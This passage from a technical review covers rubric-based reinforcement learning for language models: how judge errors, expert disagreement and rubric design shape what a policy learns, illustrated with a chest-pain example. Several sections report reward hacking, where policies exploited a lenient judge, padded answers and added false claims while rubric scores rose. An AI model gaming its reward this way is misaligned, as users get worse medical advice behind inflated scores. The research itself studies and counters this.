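Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, use this formula for answers that are simply right or wrong. Because a rubric score is a sum over criteria, the formula also applies to each criterion separately. The first term, $a$, is the same for every answer and cancels in the same way as leniency. What remains is the criterion's effective weight:

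$$w_{\text{eff}} = w\,(1-a-b)$$

A criterion with a weight of 10 and 30% errors in each direction has an effective weight of 4. One with a weight of 5 and 2% errors in each direction has an effective weight of 4.8, so it influences training more, even though the author considered it half as important.

In the chest-pain rubric, suppose the judge has a 30% error rate in each direction on whether an answer tells the man to seek emergency care, and 2% on the other criteria. The effective weights are then 4.0 for emergency care, 5.8 for warning signs, 3.8 for the explanation and −7.7 for false reassurance.

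| Answer | Points without errors | Points at effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| A: tells him to call an ambulance | 10 | 4.0 |
| B: warning signs, explanation and false reassurance | 2 | 1.9 |
| C: warning signs and explanation | 10 | 9.6 |
| D: tells him to call an ambulance and explains | 14 | 7.8 |

D should win, but on average the judge scores C higher, even though C never tells the man what to do. The judge's errors are random and don't favour any answer, but they still shift training towards criteria that are easy to agree on, such as whether an answer lists warning signs, and away from criteria that need judgment. As a result, training weights the criteria differently from the rubric, in a way nobody chose.

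Kappa gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If physicians' verdicts served as the reward, all their disagreement was random error, and the errors left the overall pass rate unchanged, $1-a-b$ would equal the square root of kappa. At the HealthBench kappa of 0.36, a criterion would keep 60% of its weight, and at 0.81 it would keep 90%.

A developer who knew the error rates could divide each weight by $1-a-b$. The emergency criterion would then need a weight of 25 to count as 10, and the random scatter it adds to a score would grow from 4.6 points to 11.5. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects pass/fail rewards for errors, using one pair of error rates for all the data. A single pair wouldn't restore the balance within a rubric, because it would rescale every criterion by the same factor.

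### When noise only slows learning

When a reward only marks answers right or wrong, random errors may matter less than the chest-pain example suggests. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of training mathematically. If $1-a-b$ is positive, a policy that sometimes gives correct answers eventually gives only correct ones, and errors only slow it down. If $1-a-b$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. The team also trained a small model to write Python programs, with errors added to the rewards, and the switch from learning to getting worse came at about the predicted point.

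Other experiments with checkable answers also show that models can tolerate many wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. False passes tend to do more harm than false failures. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when 10% of correct answers were marked wrong, and to 46.8 when 10% of incorrect answers were marked right.

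These results don't carry over fully to rubrics. A policy that can meet every criterion at once may still learn to do so under noise, but more slowly. But criteria often compete, for example when a short answer has no room for everything or a small model can't reliably do everything the rubric asks. The effective weights then determine which criteria the policy drops, so random errors can change what it learns as well as how fast.

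### Errors that depend on style

Random errors tend to average out over many answers, but errors that depend on an answer's style do not. Suppose a judge wrongly passes unmet criteria 10% of the time in short answers and 30% of the time in long ones. A long answer that fails criteria worth 30 points then scores six points higher, on average, than a short answer that fails the same criteria. The policy gets more reward for longer answers, so it will probably learn to write them, even though no criterion mentions length.

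Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one experiment they review, the checker accepted any arithmetic answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because correct answers still earned more reward.

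An expert's taste can have the same effect as a faulty checker. If physicians tend to pass replies that sound thorough, and developers choose a judge because its grades match theirs, the judge will probably reward thoroughness even where the rubric doesn't ask for it.

### Rubric authors with different standards

In all these examples, there is a correct verdict that the judge can fail to reach. When rubric authors want different things, training has to settle their disagreement somehow, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

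Suppose ten physicians each write a tenth of the rubrics. Six of them award one point for a reminder that the answer comes from an AI, and four deduct ten points for it because they find it cold. If nothing in a question reveals who wrote its rubric, the policy can't include the reminder for some physicians and omit it for others. Including it lowers the score by 3.4 points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4), so the policy should learn to leave it out.

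Group-relative training can nevertheless teach the policy to include the reminder. Suppose half of the answers in each group contain the reminder and the answers are otherwise equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better half an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1, however many points separate them. With six authors in favour and four against, the reminder's average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. This average depends only on how many authors favour the reminder, so the four authors' strong objections carry no extra weight. Real answers also differ in other ways, so the size of the weights still has some influence. Versions of the method without this division, such as Dr. GRPO, would teach the policy to leave the reminder out, in line with the average points.

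The policy can learn several standards if the questions contain clues about who wrote their rubrics. If psychiatrists write all the rubrics on suicidal thoughts and family doctors write all those on colds, the policy can follow the psychiatrists' standard on suicidal thoughts and the family doctors' standard on colds. Developers might want this, but it could also turn one author's quirk into the model's standard for a whole subject.

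Contested criteria probably gain influence as training continues. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates them. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all answers in a group, depending on the model and data set. After the policy has learned the obvious requirements, the remaining differences between answers are more likely to involve criteria that are hard to meet or hard to judge. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation enlarges these differences when the standard deviation is small.

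### How much rubric rewards improve scores

Rubric rewards raise the scores that researchers usually report. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared them with rewards from a judge that rated each answer without a rubric. In relative terms, the policy trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

They also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, with rewards from several sources, and tested them on 1,000 others.

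| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. A judge with a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well as a judge with a rubric written without a reference answer. The physicians' rubrics were no better for training than the model's best ones, although the test used physicians' rubrics. This is among the closest published results to a comparison of rubric authors, but it compares physicians as a group with a model. Two policies can earn similar totals by meeting different criteria, so policies with similar scores may behave differently.

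In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). This fits Dawes's argument that the exact weights often matter little.

The HealthBench gains may be partly inflated. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both during training and in the main test, so a policy that learned which flawed answers this judge accepts would have scored higher in both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because that test has an answer key.

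### Judge errors that grow during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested how far a policy exploits its judge. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. A panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the judge's score and the panel's came from the verdicts, not the criteria.

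On answers the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. On medical questions, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were false passes and 6.8% were false failures. The formula for effective weight uses the rate of false passes among unmet criteria ($a$) and of false failures among met criteria ($b$). If about 30% of the criteria were truly met, which is roughly the share for the untrained model, $a$ would be about 15% and $b$ about 23%. A criterion would then keep about 63% of its weight with GPT-4o-mini and 82% with GPT-OSS-120B.

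Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Rejected new passes, medicine | Rejected new passes, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising shares alone don't prove that the policy learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini, because once real improvements become rare, most new passes will be mistakes even if the judge errs no more often than before. The scores are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score also peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached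 0.316 and was still rising at the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini at similar rates.

In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the answer met only part of a requirement, such as one of two items. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something too general or only related to the requirement. These proportions hardly changed during training. The better judge made the same types of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

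Physicians could disagree about some of these cases too. A judge that accepts "call an ambulance if it gets worse" as emergency advice applies the criterion generously, as a lenient physician might. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only verdicts that the whole panel rejected. They call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. Each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

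They also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the judge's score didn't reveal the decline.

### Dropping or reweighting unreliable criteria

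If unreliable verdicts distort training, removing the criteria that cause them may help. *RAR²* (2026), by a team at Tencent and several universities, had a judge assess each of 16 answers five times on every criterion, since more repetitions brought little further benefit. Training uses a criterion for that group of answers only if the differences between the answers are probably at least as large as the noise remaining in the judge's average verdict.

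The filter raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a larger model's from 69.7% to 74.3%. Across five test sets, the average gains were 3.1 and 3.7 points. The comparison policies also learned from averages of repeated verdicts, so the gains come from dropping criteria, not just from asking the judge more often. Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the rubric signals on HealthBench.

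This instability resembles occasion noise, since a single model is contradicting itself. A judge can also reliably repeat a verdict that half of all physicians would reject, so reliability does not guarantee validity. When the team made the judge always choose its most likely output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

Dropping a criterion also reduces its effective weight to zero. In the chest-pain example, judge errors lowered the emergency criterion's effective weight from 10 to 4, and a filter could remove the criterion entirely. The trained policies still did better on the complete rubrics, so the filter helped on average. But it could remove an important criterion that is hard to judge, so the method lets developers protect chosen criteria.

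Yazdani and colleagues keep all the criteria but give more influence to those that best separate good answers from bad ones. With a small Qwen model, their method raised the average share of criteria met across four data sets from 73.4% to 75.1%. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. They trained each policy only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

They also added artificial errors to the verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched the originals. Their method did better than a simple score when the errors affected only some criteria. It did slightly worse when all criteria were equally noisy or when the judge was more lenient towards longer answers. The method looks for agreement among criteria, so it can't easily detect a bias they all share.

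This approach assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality. If a minority of physicians want something that otherwise good answers tend to lack, their criterion will look uninformative and lose influence. Like the statistical methods for combining graders, the calculation can't distinguish a poor criterion from an unusual but defensible standard.

### What the rubric leaves out

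Even a perfect judge would reward only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this limitation separately from judge errors, using the medical policy trained with the more accurate judge. A panel compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

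The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales, without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers also became much longer and contained more false claims. A stronger judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In a comparison of all four policies, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one.

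The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on the first kind and 22.5% on the second. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. They also trained only one policy in each setting.

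*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames how rubrics add up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times and scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score on the criteria for individual conversations, which is the usual HealthBench score, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

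Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the same model judged responses against both. Whether the trained model had improved therefore depended on which set the researchers used.

In one case, a user writes only that their baby has a fever. The trained policy's reply runs to almost 11,000 characters and fails both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% left the consensus score about the same, so length was not the whole problem. Before any training, the researchers also edited the model's answers to see which changes affected the reward. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the score by about one point.

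The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. Adding conditions that cancel a group's points, such as when an answer delays urgent care, raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the usual score. The consensus score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

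Both studies used models to compare answers without a rubric, and those models have their own standards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models from different companies preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Judges can still disagree about what a good answer is when there is no rubric. The medical result is more convincing because both judges' preferences agree with the results on the consensus criteria.

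### Better and more detailed rubrics

Several teams have changed the rubrics and kept the rest of the training the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric must above all be accurate about the best answers. In theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

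where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer scored 0.9 gains about 55 times as much as one scored 0.5. An error among the highest scores therefore does far more harm than one among the lowest.

GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics and then improved them by working out what distinguished pairs of strong answers. The medical policy's answers beat those of a comparison model 21.7% of the time when it was trained with the original rubrics and 34.4% with the improved ones, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, the win rate began to fall after about 60 steps with the original rubrics and about 160 with the improved ones.

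The improved rubrics picked the better of two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. For weaker answers, they succeeded 69.8% of the time. The preferences used to calculate the win rates came from GPT-4.1, not an expert. Experts probably also disagree most about which of two strong answers is better. If so, there may be no single correct ranking of strong answers for a rubric to match.

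Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. This raised the score on held-out expert rubrics to 41.5, from 39.2 with human-written rubrics alone. Human-written rubrics did better than model-written ones on seven of nine measures, unlike in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different prompts and rubrics, so neither shows whether experts' rubrics are worth their extra cost in training.

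Their results on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a model compares answers, suggest that much of the improvement came from longer answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
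| Human-written rubrics plus criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after the correction for length. The added criteria raised it by almost nine more points, or just over two after the correction. Some of the gain linked to length may be real improvement, as with the lawyers' preference for longer answers.

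Rezaei and colleagues also proved that leaving out criteria can change the direction of training only by a limited amount, which grows with the total weight of the missing criteria. Nearly the same proof covers two experts who accept the same verdicts but choose different weights. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average training updates under their rubrics before any division by the standard deviation, then

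$$\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert \le K \sum_j |w_{1j} - w_{2j}|$$

where $K$ depends on the policy and not on the weights. The sum counts a criterion that only one expert included at its full weight. Two experts with similar weights must therefore teach a policy similar things at any given step, although small differences could accumulate over a long run. If their weights differ a lot, the inequality allows a large difference in training but doesn't show that one will occur.

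*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) tested deliberately damaged rubrics, including ambiguous and contradictory ones. A policy trained on ambiguous rubrics scored 43.7 on a sample of HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics with negated criteria scored only 4.3. Ambiguous criteria apparently harm training much less than negated ones. The contradictory rubrics closely resemble a conflict between experts, but their contradictions were artificial. Experts who disagree each have a consistent aim, and a policy might learn to satisfy one of them or to find a compromise.

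Some differences between physicians' rubrics may have little effect on training. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) condensed similar physician-written criteria from one part of HealthBench into 29 general ones, such as remaining faithful to the patient's data. A model then selects the relevant criteria for each question. Policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the physicians' original rubrics, even though the tests used detailed physician-written rubrics. A policy may have learned mostly what the physicians had in common, because it couldn't predict what a particular physician would add. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't compare individual physicians.

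### Pooling several experts' criteria

Developers could respond to disagreement by combining every expert's criteria into one rubric. This may reward long answers that include something for each expert but that no expert would have wanted. No published training experiment appears to have tested this conjecture.

Suppose ten experts each write 11 criteria, of which five are common to all and six are unique to that expert. The pooled rubric has 65 criteria. An answer that fully satisfies one expert and ignores the others' additions meets 11 of them, or 17%. To get a full score, an answer must also meet 54 criteria that this expert didn't ask for.

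Experts might dislike the extra material but not write a criterion against it. Let an added point be worth 1 to the expert who asked for it and cost each of the other $n-1$ experts $c$, because it makes the answer longer or hides the main advice. Adding it helps the experts as a group only if

$$1 > (n-1)\,c$$

With ten experts, a loss of just over 0.11 each is enough to make the addition harmful overall. The pooled rubric would still reward it, because the rubric includes the benefit but not the loss.

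The training results so far are consistent with this. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, policies trained on rubrics that mostly reward inclusion learned to write much longer answers, even though the rubrics didn't combine several experts' criteria. Combining them would probably strengthen the incentive to write longer answers, since each expert adds things to include. It might not if the experts also wrote penalties for irrelevant material or mostly asked for the same things.

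The way a developer combines the verdicts also affects how long a model's answers are. The policies that Yazdani and colleagues trained with their method gave answers 11% to 48% shorter on average, depending on the model, than policies trained on ordinary rubric scores. On two of the three models, the shorter answers met almost exactly the same share of criteria. A pooled rubric might therefore do less harm with a different formula.

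A direct test would need several independently written rubrics for each question, like the drafts behind the Chinese legal benchmark LexRubric. Researchers could train a separate policy on each expert's rubrics, one on the pooled criteria and one on the criteria that most experts share. Each expert would then score answers from all the policies with their own rubric and also choose the better answer in pairs, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. If pooling has the suspected effect, the pooled policy would score well on every expert's rubric but lose when experts compare whole answers. Researchers would also need to repeat the training with the same rubrics, because two policies can differ by chance even when they are trained on the same expert's rubrics.

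## Ways of handling disagreement

Two experts may disagree because one overlooked a sentence, because the question left something out, because a criterion is vague, or because they want different things from an answer. No single response suits all four cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends sorting tasks before deciding how to handle disagreement. Researchers should remove disagreement if annotators only have to count how often a name occurs in a document, because any disagreement there is error. They should keep it if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs, for example to judge whether a remark is sexist. Many rubric criteria fall between these two kinds of task.

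In the chest-pain example, Answer B tells the man to call an ambulance if the pain gets worse. Suppose half of physicians think this counts as telling him to seek emergency care and half don't. Developers could respond in at least five ways, and what the policy learns would depend on which one they chose.

### Repairing the task

The most obvious response is to supply the missing details, reword the criterion, or have experts discuss the case until they agree or someone decides it. This works best when the disagreement comes from oversights or missing information. In HealthBench, for example, physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation lacked context.

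*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) examines which disagreements discussion can settle. In the study, 316 online workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers who disagreed discussed the case in small groups, and then each gave a final answer, which could be "irresolvable". Groups reached agreement less often when their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. However, workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount also agreed less often, so some of the agreement in other groups may have come from members giving in to one persistent person.

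Trained experts also leave many disputes unresolved. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, sort 10,349 half-minute segments of sleep recordings into five stages. The panels disagreed on 4,543 segments. Panel members then took turns reviewing these segments, reading their colleagues' reasons and supporting their own with rules from the classification guidelines. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes remained. Disputes were most likely to persist when the experts disagreed about whether the signal contained a particular feature, such as slow waves. The experts were applying the same rules but disagreed about what they saw, so a lasting disagreement needn't be about values. Some of the remaining disputes might have been resolvable, because each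 expert had only one turn and the first reviewer couldn't answer later arguments.

When annotators disagree, studies of AI in medicine often let one person decide. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist ruled on the questions about patients' records that two annotators had answered differently. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how far such rulings can be trusted. Their annotators looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, and GPT-5 searched for errors they had missed. Medical experts and, separately, fact-checkers then reviewed 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed.

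Most of the annotators' mistakes were errors they had overlooked. In about 70% of comparisons, an annotator had accepted a passage that a medical expert considered wrong, so a majority vote among annotators would have preserved many mistakes. But when two adjudicators reviewed the same passage, medical experts disagreed with each other 19% of the time and fact-checkers 33%. The adjudicators also read comments describing the alleged errors before they finished, which may have made them more likely to judge a passage wrong.

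Disagreements are easier to fix when developers know what caused them. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with expert-based rubrics, experts examine the cases where they and the automated judge disagree. They decide whether the fault lies in the model's answer, the judge, the rubric for that question, or the general criterion behind the rubric. The fix depends on the cause, so a flawed rubric calls for a new wording or weight, not a correction to the judge. Chen and Zhang (2023) similarly score cases separately for ambiguity and disagreement. They collect more context for the ambiguous cases and send the disputed ones for discussion, which produces new guidelines.

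Revising a task sometimes fails to resolve disagreement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked each of five medical claims against research abstracts. Agreement remained low, even though the researchers had already revised the task over several rounds with experts' feedback. Strict definitions can also produce close agreement while grouping very different things together. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their raters agreed closely, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

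Developers could reword the chest-pain criterion as "tells the patient to call an ambulance now, whether or not the pain gets worse". Physicians who had misunderstood the old wording would welcome this. Physicians who think it reasonable to wait would apply the new wording correctly but object to it, so they would agree with the other graders on the verdict and disagree about the criterion. Developers could tell the two groups apart by asking graders to say whether they endorse a reworded criterion as well as to apply it.

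### Rewarding only what experts agree on

Another option is to train only on uncontested judgments, which developers can do when they write the rubric. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), several models propose medical criteria, and the final rubric reflects their consensus. Two experts compared 136 consensus criteria with 136 written by a single model, without knowing the source of each, and both rated the consensus criteria as more clinically relevant. But the consensus was among models, which may overlook the same things.

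Developers can also drop judgments during training. *RAR²* removes criteria on which a judge contradicts itself. Its experts considered about one in eight of the criteria they checked inapplicable, and the filter had removed most of those. *Judging the Judges* (2026) removes whole answers. If the gap between two judges' ratings of an answer exceeds a set share of the largest possible gap, the answer's reward is replaced with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

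This approach works well when contested judgments are mostly mistakes or concern minor matters. It is risky when experts disagree most about dangerous situations, and some evidence suggests that they do. In HealthBench, physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% of cases about how a reply expresses uncertainty. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed slightly more about suicidal thoughts than about ADHD.

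*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently a person needs care, on a scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and the researchers classed 217 of them, almost a third, as ambiguous. Agreement between the physicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.04 on the ambiguous cases and 0.86 on the rest. The gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers sorted the cases by how far apart the ratings were. Still, a policy trained only on the clear cases would get no guidance on almost a third of the cases in the benchmark.

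Developers could require experts to agree on optional criteria but keep a criterion about a possibly fatal error even if only a minority of experts support it. They would then have to decide which errors count as possibly fatal, and experts may disagree about that too.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers object to producing a single correct label. According to Jafari and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues argued in 2023 for a "perspectivist" approach, in which data sets keep annotators' different judgments as information. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict on Answer B can't tell whether one physician objected or almost half did.

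In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a single network with a separate output for each annotator. The shared part of the network learns what the annotators have in common, and the spread of the predictions indicates how contested a case is. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues let developers choose whose judgments count. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, a model predicts how each annotator would label a case, and the system reports the verdict of juries drawn to match that make-up.

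The choice of jurors can decide the outcome. Suppose 75% of emergency physicians and 25% of family doctors reject Answer B's advice to "call an ambulance if the pain gets worse". A jury of nine emergency physicians and three family doctors would, on average, cast 7.5 of its 12 votes against Answer B. A jury of three emergency physicians and nine family doctors would cast 4.5.

It may be hard to train models of individual physicians on rubric verdicts. HealthBench has about 330 verdicts per physician, which is plenty for estimating how lenient each one is, but leniency explains little of the disagreement. A useful model would have to predict how a given physician reacts to a particular kind of case, and the data has no repeated gradings to separate that physician's standards from passing moods.

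The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues don't need to know who made each choice. In one version, the model gives every answer an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and training fits them to people's choices between answers:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large $\sigma$. Developers can then rank answers by a value near the bottom of each distribution instead of the average, which favours answers that few people would find terrible. On the data set that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, this made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful replies. The spread doesn't reveal why people differ, however, so careless raters and principled ones have the same effect on it.

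More recently, Jafari and colleagues proposed that experts state their clinical framework before they rate anything, so that every rating comes with the standard behind it. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to ratings from clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for developers of a general-purpose chatbot, who can't know in advance whether a user will be in crisis. The proposal also assumes that experts can describe their standards accurately, which the earlier study of business proposals gave some reason to doubt.

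Linzmayer and colleagues kept the physicians' full range of ratings for the 217 ambiguous cases and compared it with the answers 12 models gave when asked five times. No model closely matched the physicians' distribution. On the four-level scale, the models' answers were on average 0.82 to 0.96 levels away from it and were generally more concentrated.

A model needs to predict the disagreement, but it isn't clear that its own advice should match that distribution. If 60% of physicians would send a patient to the emergency department and 40% would have the patient see a doctor the next day, a model that matched them would choose between those two answers at random, in those proportions. Two people with identical symptoms could then get different advice.

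Training still requires one reward for each answer, so developers who keep every judgment must eventually choose an average, a cautious low value or a jury. Keeping the judgments lets them compare these options and switch later without collecting new labels.

### Choosing a standard openly

If experts want different things, developers could have an accountable body choose a rule. That body might be a medical society that issues a clinical guideline, or the developer itself, which could publish a specification of how its models should behave. Graders would then apply the rule whether or not they agree with it.

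The main argument for publishing an explicit rule is that every other method also chooses a standard, but less visibly. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. Strict disclaimers may protect people who rely too much on a chatbot but drive away others who have nowhere else to turn. Psychiatrists have no special authority to settle such a trade-off, and patients, carers and community health workers might settle it differently. These groups can object to the rule only if they know what it is.

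A published standard also makes it possible for a grader to be right or wrong, as Spring Health's rule on AI disclosure did. Some benchmarks already rely partly on published standards. The physicians who wrote rubrics for Zheng and colleagues consulted guidelines and local practice, and senior clinicians checked about a fifth of the cases for agreement with Chinese and international guidelines. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a proposal to base rubrics on version-controlled guidelines instead of individual opinion. Developers could then trace a criterion to its source and revise it when the guideline changes.

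Guidelines don't always agree, though. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (2018) describes a table of breast-cancer screening advice from seven accredited medical bodies, in which one recommendation is a mammogram every year and another is one every two years. A developer that wants to follow a guideline has to pick one. Guidelines may also contain little about tone, length or how a chatbot should describe itself, which rubric criteria often cover. A developer that fills these gaps with its own specification has commercial interests in the result. Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticise, but they could still be wrong.

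This response suits conflicts of values where people need consistent treatment and someone must be accountable for the result. It is a poor way to settle factual questions that more evidence could resolve.

### Letting the answer depend on the user

The remaining option is to stop looking for one best answer. A rubric can require different advice for users in different situations, or reward a reply for explaining that professionals disagree and why.

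Breast-cancer screening is a good case for presenting both views. A woman who asks how often to have a mammogram has time to think, and the answer may depend on how she weighs the chance of an earlier diagnosis against the risk of unnecessary treatment. If a reply gave only one medical organization's advice, she might not realize that the choice is partly hers.

Models may be better at describing such disagreements than at settling them. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for each ambiguous case and asked it to identify the main point of dispute and choose a level of urgency. An expert physician reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and rated the model's account of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average. The physician agreed with the model's choice of urgency in only ten of those cases, and with the panel's median rating in six.

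### What the policy would learn about chest pain

The table shows the advantages that the four chest-pain answers would receive under different ways of handling the disputed criterion. The first two rows come from the first section. Answers A and D tell the man to call an ambulance now, B tells him to call only if the pain gets worse, and C gives no instruction.

| Treatment of the emergency-care criterion | A | B | C | D |
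|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires "call now" | +0.23 | −1.61 | +0.23 | +1.15 |
| Accepts "call if it gets worse" | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 |
| Removed because experts disagree | −1.07 | −0.53 | +1.60 | 0.00 |
| Kept, but B receives the average reward of the others | −0.82 | 0.00 | −0.82 | +1.63 |
| Scored by the average of all physicians | −0.10 | −1.31 | −0.10 | +1.51 |

Removing the criterion has the worst result. The policy learns to give answers like C, which never tell the man to get help, although every physician agreed that A and D met the criterion and C didn't. They disagreed only about B. Neutralising B alone avoids this, but the policy then learns nothing from B's false reassurance, which all the physicians considered a fault.

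Repairing the task, adopting an official rule, or using a jury leads to one of the first two rows. Which one depends on the wording of the task or rule, or on who is on the jury. A distributional model that ranks answers by their low values would produce the first row because it would follow the stricter physicians. Ranking by averages would produce the last row.

If the rubric makes the required advice depend on how long the tightness has lasted, the first row applies again, because this man's has lasted half an hour. For a user whose tightness passed within seconds, the same rubric might instead require advice to book a prompt appointment. Over many such prompts, the policy could learn to adjust its advice to the duration, or to ask about it when the user hasn't said.

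### One reply for each user

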